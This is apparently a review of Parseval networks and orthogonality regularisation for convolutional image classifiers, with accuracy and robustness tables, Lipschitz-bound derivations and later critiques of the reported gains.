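Keeping only the first two terms in the bracket gives the Parseval update with β = ½, as Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) pointed out in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*. The iteration converges if every singular value lies between 0 and √2, and scaling the matrix down beforehand ensures that none is too large. A singular value of 0.5 reaches 0.999 in four steps at β = ½, but takes about 12,000 steps, or 31 epochs on CIFAR, at β = 0.0003.

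Meanwhile the classification loss keeps pushing the weights away. Suppose its gradient steadily stretches one singular value with strength g. At a learning rate η, the training step adds ηg to the deviation and the Parseval update removes about 2βd, so the two balance at

d = ηg / 2β.

The learning rate for the CIFAR networks started at 0.1, which puts the balance point at a deviation of 167g, and momentum makes it larger. By the last 40 epochs the learning rate had fallen to 0.0008, which lowers the deviation to 1.3g. Since β stays fixed while the learning rate drops, the weights should be much closer to orthogonal at the end of training than at the start.

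Cisse and colleagues plotted the singular values of a fully connected network after Parseval training on CIFAR-10, and the values clustered tightly around 1. Ordinary training gave a wide spread, and weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, left many values near zero. Anil and colleagues warned that the Parseval penalty may leave the weights far from orthonormal if training stops early or the gradients are large. They saw this happen on MNIST, although the penalty still had a useful regularising effect.

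Anil and colleagues instead ran the Björck-Bowie iteration inside the network, so that every layer always used nearly orthonormal weights. Two or three iterations per pass were enough during training, and 15 or more at the end tightened the bound. The two methods use the same formula, and Brau and colleagues describe the penalty with the right step size as the projection itself, stopped after a few steps. Because it stops early, the penalty leaves the weights only close to orthogonal, so it gives no strict Lipschitz bound and no certificate.

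### Convolutions and residual sums

A convolution applies the same weights at every position, so each input value affects several outputs. Cisse and colleagues analysed a one-dimensional filter of width 2k + 1. Laying out the input for matrix multiplication repeats each value up to 2k + 1 times, which can increase the input's l2 norm by a factor of √(2k + 1). They therefore gave the flattened filter matrix orthonormal rows and divided the layer's output by that factor. By the same reasoning, a 3 × 3 filter on an image repeats each value up to nine times, so the output is divided by 3.

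The true norm is often far below this worst case. A filter that copies the central pixel has a row of length 1 and leaves the image unchanged, so its true norm is 1, but the rescaling divides its output by three. Ten such layers would make the signal about 59,000 times smaller. Later work on orthogonal convolutions computes the true norm.

Residual networks needed a different correction because each block computes a sum, x + φ(x), which can double a change in its input even when φ is 1-Lipschitz. The main CIFAR network had 12 blocks, so the sums alone could amplify a change by a factor of up to 2¹², or 4,096. Cisse and colleagues replaced each sum with a weighted average, αx + (1 − α)φ(x), with α between 0 and 1, which is 1-Lipschitz if φ is.

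Gradient descent updates both coefficients, so their sum drifts away from 1. The projection in step 3 restores the sum to 1 by subtracting the same amount from each coefficient and replacing any negative result with zero. For example, 0.7 and 0.5 become 0.6 and 0.4, while 1.3 and 0.1 become 1 and 0.

### The last layer and batch normalisation

The Parseval update applies only to hidden layers. The last layer, which turns features into class scores, gets ordinary weight decay. Cisse and colleagues relied on this weight decay to control the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, but it discourages large weights without setting an upper limit on them, and they did not report the resulting value of Λ.

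The size of the last layer's weights matters less than it might seem, because larger scores increase the margin and Λ together. For the same reason, Tsuzuku and colleagues objected that the original argument relies on the Lipschitz constant alone, which is a poor indicator of robustness. An unconstrained last layer also lets the network lower its log-loss by scaling up its scores, without moving images away from the decision boundary.

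Batch normalisation is a more serious gap. It divides each channel by its standard deviation over a batch of images, then multiplies it by a learned factor. If a channel has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a learned factor of 1, the layer enlarges a change in that channel tenfold. Jia had bounded these factors in 2016, but the Parseval algorithm does not. Tsuzuku and colleagues concluded that Parseval networks cannot control the Lipschitz constant of a network with normalisation layers. Batch normalisation also cancels the rescaling of any convolution directly before it, since it divides out constant factors.

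Cisse and colleagues divided CIFAR images by the standard deviation of each colour channel, which is about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes every change to a pixel about four times as large before it reaches the first layer, and the limits on weight norms don't include this factor.

### Accuracy on clean and attacked images

The main tests used wide residual networks, 28 layers deep for CIFAR and 16 for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers from street photographs. The baselines used weight decay, batch normalisation and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Cisse and colleagues chose β on held-out images, settling on 0.0003 for both CIFAR datasets and 0.0001 for SVHN. The smaller value needs about 3,500 updates to halve a deviation, which is only three quarters of an epoch on SVHN because it had almost 600,000 training images.

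The attack was one-step FGSM with an l∞ limit, although the method is designed for l2 robustness. If a row has l2 length 1 and 2,048 equal entries, an l∞ perturbation can change its output by up to √2,048, or about 45, times as much as an l2 perturbation of the same size. Cisse and colleagues mentioned that rescaling the rows could address l∞ robustness directly, but did not try it.

They gave the size of a perturbation δ as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), 20 log₁₀(‖x‖/‖δ‖), so a higher number means a weaker attack. At an SNR of 40 the perturbation has 1% of the image's length, and at 33 it has 2.2%. Lassance (2020), in *Graphs for deep learning representations*, equated an SNR of 33 with an l∞ size of about 0.01, or 2.6 brightness levels out of 255. By that conversion, the weakest attack changes each value by about 0.4 of a brightness level, which rounding to an ordinary 8-bit image would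 remove. The strongest attack is about a third of the l∞ size that later became standard, 8/255.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with approximate l∞ sizes in brightness levels. "Orthogonality only" networks kept ordinary residual sums, while "Parseval" networks combined orthogonality with weighted averages. The "adv." columns are for networks with adversarial training, in which Cisse and colleagues replaced half of each batch with one-step adversarial examples, on the CIFAR datasets only.

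| Dataset | Images | Baseline | Orthogonality only | Parseval | Baseline, adv. | Orthogonality only, adv. | Parseval, adv. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 95.63 | 95.82 | 96.28 | 95.49 | 95.59 | 96.08 |
| | SNR 50 (0.4) | 90.16 | 91.85 | 93.03 | 91.17 | 92.31 | 92.51 |
| | SNR 45 (0.6) | 85.97 | 88.56 | 90.40 | 88.90 | 90.00 | 90.05 |
| | SNR 40 (1.1) | 76.62 | 78.79 | 81.76 | 86.75 | 87.02 | 86.89 |
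| | SNR 33 (2.6) | 67.21 | 61.38 | 69.10 | 84.87 | 85.23 | 84.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | Clean | 79.70 | 81.07 | 80.72 | 79.23 | 80.34 | 80.19 |
| | SNR 50 (0.4) | 65.76 | 70.33 | 72.43 | 67.06 | 69.27 | 73.41 |
| | SNR 45 (0.6) | 57.27 | 63.78 | 66.41 | 62.53 | 62.93 | 67.16 |
| | SNR 40 (1.1) | 44.62 | 49.97 | 55.41 | 56.71 | 53.21 | 58.86 |
| | SNR 33 (2.6) | 34.49 | 32.99 | 41.19 | 51.78 | 52.60 | 39.56 |
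| SVHN | Clean | 98.38 | 97.91 | 98.13 | – | – | – |
| | SNR 50 (0.4) | 97.04 | 97.55 | 97.86 | – | – | – |
| | SNR 45 (0.6) | 95.18 | 96.35 | 96.19 | – | – | – |
| | SNR 40 (1.1) | 92.71 | 93.73 | 93.55 | – | – | – |
| | SNR 33 (2.6) | 88.11 | 89.09 | 88.47 | – | – | – |

Clean accuracy rose on both CIFAR datasets. A 40-layer Parseval network reached 81.76% on CIFAR-100, against a published 81.12% for an ordinary wide network. On SVHN, clean accuracy fell from 98.38% to 98.13%, or about 65 more errors on 26,032 images. According to the paper's text, however, Parseval networks beat the baseline on clean images in every dataset and reach 98.44% on SVHN, a figure that is not in the table. These differences are small, and the table has no measure of variation between training runs.

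Under attack, the gains were largest against weaker perturbations. At an SNR of 40, the full method raised accuracy by 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 on CIFAR-100. At an SNR of 33, its gain on CIFAR-10 fell to 2 points, while adversarial training of the baseline added nearly 18. Orthogonality without weighted averages did worse than the baseline on both CIFAR datasets at an SNR of 33.

Cisse and colleagues recommended combining their method with adversarial training against large perturbations, but their CIFAR-100 figures contradict this. At an SNR of 33, the combination scored 39.56%, against 51.78% for adversarial training alone and 41.19% for the Parseval network without adversarial training. Between SNR 40 and 33, the orthogonality-only network lost less than a point, while the Parseval network lost 19. Such erratic numbers are another reason to distrust results from one-step attacks alone.

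Parseval networks also learned in fewer epochs than the baselines. Cisse and colleagues attributed this to well-conditioned weight matrices, the same benefit that earlier researchers had sought from orthogonal recurrent networks.

### What the hidden layers keep

Besides the convolutional networks, Cisse and colleagues trained fully connected Parseval networks with four hidden layers of 2,048 units. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these resisted FGSM better than networks trained with weight decay. On CIFAR-10 they were about as robust as adversarially trained networks, and on MNIST the most robust networks combined Parseval and adversarial training.

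To find out how the layers used their capacity, Cisse and colleagues computed the covariance of each layer's activations on CIFAR-10 and counted the directions needed to account for 99% of the covariance. The table gives this count as a percentage of the layer's dimensions, first for all classes together and then for one class at a time.

| Hidden layer | Weight decay, all classes | Parseval, all classes | Weight decay, one class | Parseval, one class |
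|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.6 | 89.0 | 34.7 | 38.4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 82.6 | 1.3 | 38.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 81.9 | 0.5 | 30.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 56.0 | 0.4 | 19.3 |

In the network with weight decay, the last two hidden layers used about 10 of their 2,048 dimensions, the same as the number of classes. The Parseval network used more than 1,100 in its last hidden layer. Adversarial training gave almost the same figures as weight decay, so it must produce robustness in some other way.

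Cisse and colleagues saw this as better use of the network's capacity. They added that each class filled far fewer dimensions than the whole dataset, which should make the classes easier to separate. Tsuzuku and colleagues saw a drawback, because a layer whose singular values are all close to 1 cannot discard features that the task does not need. The measurement does not show which view is right, because near-orthogonal layers keep most directions whether or not they are useful. A better test is how the networks perform under stronger attacks.

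### Stronger attacks, 2018 to 2020

The first outside tests of Parseval training gave mixed results. *Deep Defense* (2018) introduced a rival method, which trains a network to enlarge the perturbations needed to fool it. It compared the two methods using DeepFool, an iterative attack that looks for the smallest l2 perturbation that changes the network's answer. For a small CIFAR-10 network, Parseval training raised the average l2 norm of that perturbation from 2.6% to 3.4% of the image's norm. For a larger one, it rose only from 4.2% to 4.3%, and clean accuracy fell from 89.64% to 88.20%. On two MNIST networks, the perturbations did not get larger.

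Parseval training showed the same weakness against larger FGSM perturbations. At the largest perturbation in the *Deep Defense* tests, the larger CIFAR-10 network classified 17.74% of images correctly with Parseval training and 33.56% without it. At half that perturbation size, Parseval training had raised the small network's accuracy by 13 percentage points.

These experiments put the Parseval method at a disadvantage because they fine-tuned trained networks instead of training new ones. On MNIST, fine-tuning lasted five epochs with β = 0.0001. If the batches held 100 images, that is 3,000 updates, too few to halve a deviation from orthogonality even if each update had included every row. Each update included only 30% of the rows, so the weights may have barely moved towards orthogonality.

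Lassance, Gripon and Ortega (2018), in *Laplacian Networks*, trained Parseval networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 as a comparison for their own method. They used an 18-layer residual network, updated whole weight matrices and set β to 0.01, which halves a small deviation from orthogonality in about 35 updates. They fixed the weight of both branches of each residual sum at 0.5 and kept batch normalisation. Over ten training runs, the Parseval networks again had higher clean accuracy than the baseline, and they also did better against FGSM and DeepFool attacks.

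Lassance's 2020 thesis added a test against 20-step PGD with an l∞ limit of 0.01, which corresponds to an SNR of about 33 and is about a third of the standard 8/255. The Parseval network was trained with 33 times the β of Cisse and colleagues. Its median accuracy was 1.72%, against 1.18% for the baseline, a gain of about one image in 200. The best adversarially trained models now reach around 74% accuracy at 8/255.

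The network's robustness did not come only from masking its gradients, which can make a weak defence look strong. Lassance tested this by attacking each network with FGSM examples computed on another. On examples from a network trained with the Laplacian method, the Parseval network scored 68.21% and the baseline 61.49%. On examples computed on each other, the Parseval network scored 57.82% and the baseline 60.74%, so any advantage depended on which network the examples came from. In the thesis's DeepFool results, the Laplacian method's median radius was 50% larger than the baseline's and 12% larger than Parseval's, so Parseval's was about a third larger than the baseline's.

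Parseval training therefore pushes the decision boundary slightly further away, but not far enough to withstand a determined search for adversarial examples. Lassance, Gripon and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures*, attribute this to the very small β and the unbounded batch normalisation, which together let the training loss fall to zero. A strict Lipschitz limit would prevent that. They also compared published results for a network with a strict l2 limit built into its structure, which was more robust but misclassified 20.9% of clean images, against 10.2% for Parseval and 11.9% for the baseline. The networks also differed in other ways.

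Lassance also estimated how steeply each network's output changes within a given distance of 1,000 training images. At large distances, the Parseval network's output changed less steeply than the baseline's. But its steepness rose quickly as the distance grew, so sharp changes remained possible close to the training images, where an attacker looks for them.

Parseval training had only a small effect on robustness to non-adversarial corruption. Lassance and colleagues measured an average error of 30.5% for Parseval and 31.6% for the baseline across 15 types of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise. This gain was smaller than the one on clean images. Parseval networks were more fragile than the baseline when 40% of their activations were switched off at random.

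Later summaries did not always take the stronger attacks into account. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit et al., 2025) still lists Parseval networks among the defences that change a model's structure or training.

The gain in clean accuracy has held up better, at least on small datasets. In Lassance's thesis, clean accuracy rose from 88.1% to 89.7% on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, and from 78.7% to 80.1% on CIFAR-100 with augmentation. On ImageNet32×32, which is ImageNet with images shrunk to CIFAR size, it fell from 52.1% to 48.1%, and accuracy under random noise also fell. Lassance attributed this to trouble tuning β. A year earlier, Lassance and colleagues had left Parseval out of their ImageNet32×32 results because they could not find settings that gave good clean accuracy.

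## Orthogonality penalties and clean accuracy, 2018 to 2020

Parseval training had raised clean accuracy on CIFAR, and several groups pursued that gain without trying to defend against attacks. Bansal, Chen and Wang (2018), in *Can We Gain More from Orthogonality Regularizations in Training Deep CNNs?*, tested four penalties on image classifiers then in common use. They reported higher accuracy and faster early training, and recommended such penalties as a standard tool. Other groups found smaller gains or none.

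### Four penalties

Bansal and colleagues avoided hard constraints because repeated decompositions take too much computation. They flattened each convolutional filter into a column of W, where Cisse and colleagues had used rows, so the product that compares filters is WᵀW. Its diagonal holds the squared length of each filter, and every other entry is the inner product of two filters. Orthonormal filters give WᵀW = I. Each penalty measures the distance from that state and enters the training loss with a coefficient λ:

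- Soft orthogonality (SO) is λ‖WᵀW − I‖², where ‖·‖² again adds up the squares of all entries.
- Double soft orthogonality (DSO) is λ(‖WᵀW − I‖² + ‖WWᵀ − I‖²).
- Mutual coherence (MC) is λ times the largest absolute entry of WᵀW − I.
- The spectral restricted isometry property (SRIP) penalty is λ·σ(WᵀW − I), where σ is the spectral norm.

SO is the Parseval penalty with W transposed, but it is added to the loss instead of applied in a separate update. If W has singular values sᵢ and no more columns than rows, SO sums (sᵢ² − 1)² over all of them, while SRIP takes only the largest |sᵢ² − 1|. SRIP therefore penalises only the direction that the layer stretches or shrinks most.

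An exact spectral norm would take on the order of n³ operations for n filters. Bansal and colleagues estimated it by power iteration:

1. Draw a random vector v.
2. Compute u = (WᵀW − I)v.
3. Replace v with (WᵀW − I)u.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, by default running them twice in all, and take ‖v‖/‖u‖ as the estimate.

For example, the filters (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1, and their inner product is 0.6. WᵀW − I has rows (0, 0.6) and (0.6, 0), so with λ = 1, SO is 0.72, DSO is 1.44, and MC and SRIP are both 0.6. Power iteration from v = (1, 0) gives u = (0, 0.6) and then v = (0.36, 0). Dividing the length of the new v by the length of u gives 0.6, the correct value for SRIP.

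In larger layers the penalties differ far more. For 512 filters of length 1 in which every pair has an inner product of 0.01, SO is 26.2, SRIP is 5.11 and MC is 0.01. With λ = 0.1, SO adds 2.6 to the loss, SRIP adds 0.5 and MC adds 0.001. Bansal and colleagues gave one range of λ for all their experiments, so their comparison of the four penalties partly reflects differences in penalty strength.

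### Layers with more filters than dimensions

Some layers have more filters than each filter has entries. According to Massart's *Orthogonal regularizers in deep learning*, one layer of the 28-layer wide residual network has 160 filters with 16 entries each, so at most 16 nonzero filters can be perpendicular to one another. The 160 × 160 matrix WᵀW has rank at most 16, so at least 144 of its eigenvalues are zero. SO penalises the difference between WᵀW and the identity, whose eigenvalues are all 1. Each zero eigenvalue adds λ to the penalty, so SO cannot fall below 144λ.

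Bansal and colleagues considered this a flaw in SO and introduced DSO to fix it. Massart proved that it needs no fixing. For a matrix with m rows and n columns,

‖WᵀW − I‖² = ‖WWᵀ − I‖² + n − m,

so the two terms of DSO differ only by a constant and have the same gradient. SO already pulls a wide matrix towards orthonormal rows. DSO as Bansal and colleagues defined it is just SO with λ doubled, plus a constant. Any difference between them in an experiment must come from the doubling, from other settings or from chance.

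For a wide matrix, WᵀW − I always has an eigenvalue of −1, so SRIP cannot fall below λ. Massart showed that SRIP reaches this minimum whenever all singular values lie between 0 and √2. In such layers, it caps the spectral norm at about 1.41 but does not stop singular values from falling to zero.

### Results on CIFAR, SVHN and ImageNet

The table gives the clean accuracy that Bansal and colleagues reported for three networks, in per cent.

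| Network and dataset | No penalty | SO | DSO | MC | SRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 92.96 | 93.22 | 92.96 | 93.03 | 93.45 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 74.58 | 74.99 | 74.17 | 74.57 | 74.86 |
| Wide ResNet 28-10, CIFAR-10 | 95.84 | 96.24 | 96.14 | 96.32 | 96.40 |
| Wide ResNet 28-10, CIFAR-100 | 79.50 | 81.44 | 81.79 | 81.10 | 81.81 |
| ResNeXt 29-8-64, CIFAR-10 | 96.30 | 96.42 | 96.15 | 96.35 | 96.52 |
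| ResNeXt 29-8-64, CIFAR-100 | 81.47 | 82.41 | 80.22 | 82.38 | 83.01 |

SRIP was the best penalty in five of the six rows, with gains from 0.22 to 2.31 points. Bansal and colleagues repeated the SRIP run for the wide network on CIFAR-10 from three random starts. The results varied by less than 0.03 points, and the table shows the best one.

DSO scored more than two points below SO for ResNeXt on CIFAR-100. Bansal and colleagues attributed its weakness to WWᵀ comparing positions within filters instead of whole filters, but Massart's identity rules out this explanation. Either doubling λ caused the drop, which would make the result very sensitive to λ, or the differences between training runs are larger than most of the gains in the table.

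On SVHN, SRIP raised the clean accuracy of a 16-layer wide network from 98.37% to 98.44%, a gain of about 18 test images. On ImageNet, it cut the top-5 error of ResNet-34 from 9.84% to 8.32%, of Pre-ResNet-34 from 9.79% to 8.79%, and of ResNet-50 from 7.02% to 6.87%.

SRIP's large ImageNet gain for ResNet-34 depends on a weak baseline. Both 34-layer baselines match, to two decimals, the figures Huang and colleagues published in 2017, so Bansal and colleagues may not have retrained them. *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) lists a top-5 error of 8.58% for an ordinary ResNet-34. Compared with that, SRIP's 8.32% is a gain of 0.26 points instead of 1.52. Orthogonal weight normalisation had an error of 8.89%, which is worse than ordinary training.

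On CIFAR-100, SRIP's gain also shrinks, from 2.31 points to 0.66, when compared with the 81.15% accuracy that the wide network's developers had already reported without any orthogonality penalty.

### A penalty that fades during training

Replacing weight decay with an orthogonality penalty sped up early training but lowered final accuracy. Applying both throughout also lowered it. Bansal and colleagues therefore changed both coefficients during training. The last column of the table below estimates how many updates SO needs to halve a small deviation of a singular value from 1. Near 1, each update removes a fraction 8ηλ of the deviation, where η is the learning rate. The estimate uses the wide network's learning rate, which started at 0.1 and fell to 0.02 after epoch 60. It ignores momentum, which would reduce the later figures about tenfold.

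| Epochs | λ | Weight decay with SO or DSO | Weight decay with MC or SRIP | Updates to halve a deviation (SO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 8 (at λ = 0.1) |
| 21–50 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ or 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 870 |
| 51–70 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ or 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 8,700, then 43,000 |
| 71–120 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ or 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 4.3 million |
| 121 to the end | 0 | 10⁻⁴ or 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | No pull |

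The penalty is strong for the first 20 epochs, about as strong as the Parseval update for the next 30, and practically gone after epoch 70. An epoch has about 391 updates, so epochs 71 to 120 contain fewer than 20,000. Training continues to epoch 200, or 300 for ResNeXt.

Without the schedule, the wide network trained with SRIP lost 0.33 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on CIFAR-100. It was still more accurate than the network trained without a penalty, and the other three penalties did worse than SRIP. The schedule accounts for more than half of SRIP's gain on CIFAR-10 and about two fifths on CIFAR-100.

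Bansal and colleagues also tried an older penalty that shrinks only the largest singular value, without encouraging orthogonality. With this penalty, the wide network reached 96.07% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 80.92% on CIFAR-100, compared with 96.07% and 80.91% for SRIP without the schedule. SRIP's advantage over the older penalty on this network therefore came from the schedule, which the older penalty did not have.

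Bansal and colleagues found that the orthogonality penalty helped strongly early in training, then had a negligible effect, and sometimes hurt slightly near the end. They conjectured that orthogonality helps most at the start and becomes too strict during final fine-tuning, when the weights need more freedom. The conjecture is plausible, but they tested it only through final accuracy, and their schedule changed weight decay along with λ for two of the four penalties.

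The schedule used by Bansal and colleagues is close to the opposite of Parseval training, which pulls the weights closest to orthogonality at the end. A defence against attacks needs limits on the finished network, and nothing in their procedure limits its Lipschitz constant. They mentioned the link between spectral norms and robustness to small perturbations, but they did not measure adversarial robustness.

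### Evidence against a gain

A reviewer of the paper, which was published at NeurIPS, suggested that orthogonality might help recurrent networks more than residual networks, whose gradients are already stable. Two other groups then tested orthogonality penalties on feed-forward networks and found little benefit.

In *RePr*, Prakash, Storer and colleagues (2018) added a penalty on overlapping filters to a three-layer network with 32 filters per layer. They tried several values of the penalty weight λ and kept 0.01, which did best on held-out images. Clean accuracy rose from 72.1% to 72.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.2% to 48.3% on CIFAR-100. They judged the effect insignificant, though Bansal and colleagues had counted gains of this size as a success.

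Prakash and colleagues gained much more accuracy by using orthogonality differently. Their training procedure repeatedly removed the 30% of filters that overlapped most with others, trained the rest for a while, and then restored the removed filters with new weights orthogonal to the existing ones. The same network reached 76.4% on CIFAR-10 and 58.2% on CIFAR-100. They argued that a penalty acts on all filters alike and makes them orthogonal without making them more useful.

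Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Orthogonality Module*, objected that earlier experiments had mixed orthogonality penalties with other regularisers, so nobody could tell which caused the gains. They trained each network with and without SRIP, first with no other regulariser and then with the conventional combination of weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation. Most of their tests used point clouds, sets of points that describe a shape. The released code for SRIP contained two versions, and they ran both where they could. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent, with a slash separating the two versions.

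| Task | No regulariser | SRIP alone | Conventional | Conventional and SRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40, 3D shapes | 84.0 | 84.9 / 85.8 | 86.0 | 85.6 / 86.3 |
| MNIST digits as point clouds | 97.7 | 93.4 / 92.7 | 96.7 | 97.5 / 97.3 |
| ModelNet10, 3D shapes | 89.8 | 89.8 / 89.7 | 89.4 | 89.4 / 88.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet 28-10 | 88.8 | 89.3 | 96.3 | 96.2 |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that existing penalties bring no significant gain in accuracy over conventional training. Their CIFAR-10 result is the most directly comparable to Bansal and colleagues' work because it uses the same network. Conventional training without a penalty reached 96.3%, half a point above Bansal and colleagues' baseline and close to the 96.40% they got with SRIP. However, Zhang and colleagues reported the best accuracy of each approach without error bars. On ModelNet40, SRIP helped when it was the only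 regulariser, so some of its benefit may overlap with that of other regularisers.

SRIP showed some benefit in training stability, but not reliably. On ModelNet40 with only 440 training examples, accuracy was 66.6% with conventional training and 67.3% and 68.2% with the two versions of SRIP. At a tenfold higher learning rate, one version gained two points and the other lost almost four. With batches of two examples, accuracy fell from 36.9% with conventional training to 14.3% and 22.3% with the two versions.

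Zhang and colleagues also measured the angles between filters in 23 pretrained networks that had no orthogonality penalty. The angles clustered around 90°. They took this as a sign that ordinary training already makes filters nearly orthogonal, so a penalty may be redundant. Angles alone are weak evidence for this. In the example of 512 filters with inner products of 0.01, every angle is 89.4°, yet the largest singular value is about 2.5.

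The ordinary filter penalty did better in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, who compared it with their own penalty on the whole convolution. On CIFAR-100 it raised the clean accuracy of ResNet-18 from 75.3% to 76.5%. With labels for only a tenth of the training images, the gain was about twice as large, from 31.2% to 33.7%. Harandi and Fernando had also seen their largest gain on the dataset with the fewest training images. Most of these results are consistent with a modest benefit that shrinks as data and other regularisers improve.

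### Relaxed penalties

Another response was to drop part of the constraint, as *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) did in BigGAN, an image generator. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns random numbers into images, against a discriminator, which tries to tell those images from real ones. Truncation, which means drawing the random numbers from a narrower range after training, gives better but less varied images. In some large models it produced badly distorted images instead, and Brock and colleagues wanted a smoother generator that would tolerate it.

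They started from a penalty that Brock had helped to introduce in *Neural Photo Editing with Introspective Adversarial Networks* (2016), and considered the full condition WᵀW = I too limiting. The version that worked best was

β‖WᵀW ⊙ (1 − I)‖²,

where 1 is a matrix of ones and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The factor (1 − I) deletes the diagonal of WᵀW, so the penalty pushes filters towards right angles and leaves their lengths free. With this penalty 60% of models tolerated truncation, against 16% without it.

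Image quality before truncation barely changed. The Inception Score (higher is better) rose from 98.76 to 99.31, well within the variation between runs. When Brock and colleagues put strong orthogonality penalties on the discriminator, training became stable but performance dropped substantially.

The relaxed penalty does not limit the spectral norm, which is the layer's largest singular value. The filters (2, 0) and (0, 0.5) are perpendicular, so their penalty is zero, yet a layer with these filters doubles any change along the first input axis. BigGAN controlled the spectral norm separately, with spectral normalisation.

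*Towards Better Orthogonality Regularization with Disentangled Norm in Training Deep CNNs* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) returned to classifiers and compared strict and relaxed penalties. The strict penalty has one term for the correlations between filters and a smaller one for the filters' lengths. The relaxed penalty exempts the most strongly correlated pairs, on the theory that a wide layer has far more dimensions than are needed to represent the data. The table gives mean clean accuracy over three runs, with standard deviations between 0.08 and 0.22 points.

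| Network | No penalty | SRIP | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.65 | 91.75 | 91.57 | 91.88 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 93.25 | 93.47 | 93.15 | 93.51 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 76.51 | 77.10 | 77.07 | 77.33 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 77.43 | 77.71 | 78.10 | 78.48 |
| Wide ResNet 28-10, CIFAR-100 | 79.32 | 80.11 | 79.71 | 80.21 |

The relaxed penalty beat the strict one on every network, though its margins over SRIP are often within the noise. SRIP gained 0.79 points on the wide network, about a third of what Bansal and colleagues had reported. Wu and colleagues' figures do not show the sharp fall in gains from strict orthogonality that they described for deeper models. On CIFAR-100 the strict penalty gained 0.56 points on ResNet-18, 0.53 on ResNet-34 and 0.67 on ResNet-50. It gained 0.39 on the very wide network, and on the narrow CIFAR-10 networks it lowered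 accuracy by about 0.1 points at every depth.

Their strict penalty did not enforce orthogonality closely in practice. In the first group of layers of the trained wide network, the average squared filter length was 0.06 instead of 1. Wu and colleagues attributed this to the classification loss, which dominates training and pulls the weights away from orthogonality, more so in wider networks. Song, Sebe and Wang found a similar conflict in networks with a matrix-decomposition layer, where existing orthogonality methods made the layer's input better conditioned, as intended, but hurt the network's performance.

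### Choosing the coefficient

The published coefficients span several orders of magnitude.

| Work | Penalty and task | Values | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Photo Editing with Introspective Adversarial Networks* | Full condition, CIFAR-100 | 0.001 and 0.1 | Accuracy 73.49% and 73.54%, against 73.29% without a penalty |
| Prakash and colleagues | Normalised filters, CIFAR | Several, 0.01 best | Gains of about a point at best |
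| Brock and colleagues | Relaxed, GAN generator | 0.00001 to 0.01 | Chose 0.0001 |
| Wang and colleagues | Whole convolution, CIFAR-100 | 0.05 to 1.0 | Best accuracy at 0.1 |

These values are not interchangeable, because the penalties add up different quantities and the networks differ in size. In the 2016 experiment, a hundredfold change in the coefficient made almost no difference to accuracy, but that is to be expected when the penalty added only a quarter of a point. For penalties on the whole convolution, *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes the coefficient as a way to trade accuracy against orthogonality.

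None of these sweeps covered ImageNet classification. Wang and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.01 on ImageNet, a tenth of their best value on CIFAR-100. Instead of fixing the coefficient, Wu and colleagues adjusted λ until the penalty made up about 10% of the total loss at epoch 10, and reduced λ later if the penalty's share grew too large. This makes the setting easier to transfer between networks, but their relaxed penalty also needs an estimate of how many dimensions the data occupy, which they set separately for each family of networks.

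## Why limiting every layer's norm can cost accuracy: the arguments of 2018 and 2019

The penalties described so far pull weights towards orthogonality but don't guarantee it. A certificate needs a hard limit on every layer's norm, and networks trained under such limits have tended to fit even their training data poorly. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) argued in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* that this comes from the way people impose the limit, not from a small Lipschitz constant itself.

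They first proved that robust classifiers with small Lipschitz constants exist. If images of different classes always lie more than a distance c apart, some function with Lipschitz constant 2/c classifies all of them correctly under any perturbation smaller than c/2. They measured that 95% of CIFAR-10 images lie at least 4.58 in l2 distance from the nearest image of another class, which would allow a radius of 2.29. The function in their proof only measures the distance to the nearest known example, and they expected it to generalise badly. Still, the proof rules out the explanation that certificates are weak because the classes lie too close together.

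### The looseness of the product bound

The product of the layers' norms is only an upper limit on a network's Lipschitz constant. Holding the product down therefore also forbids some functions that are themselves perfectly smooth. The absolute value |x| is the standard example. Its output never changes faster than its input, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Two ReLUs can build it:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

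The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), and its weight matrix, a column with entries 1 and −1, has spectral norm √2. The last layer adds the two results with the row (1, 1), which also has spectral norm √2. The product of the two norms is 2, twice the network's true Lipschitz constant. This bound is too high because it allows for both units being active at once, while one of them is always off. Dividing each matrix by √2 brings both norms to 1, but the network then outputs |x|/2.

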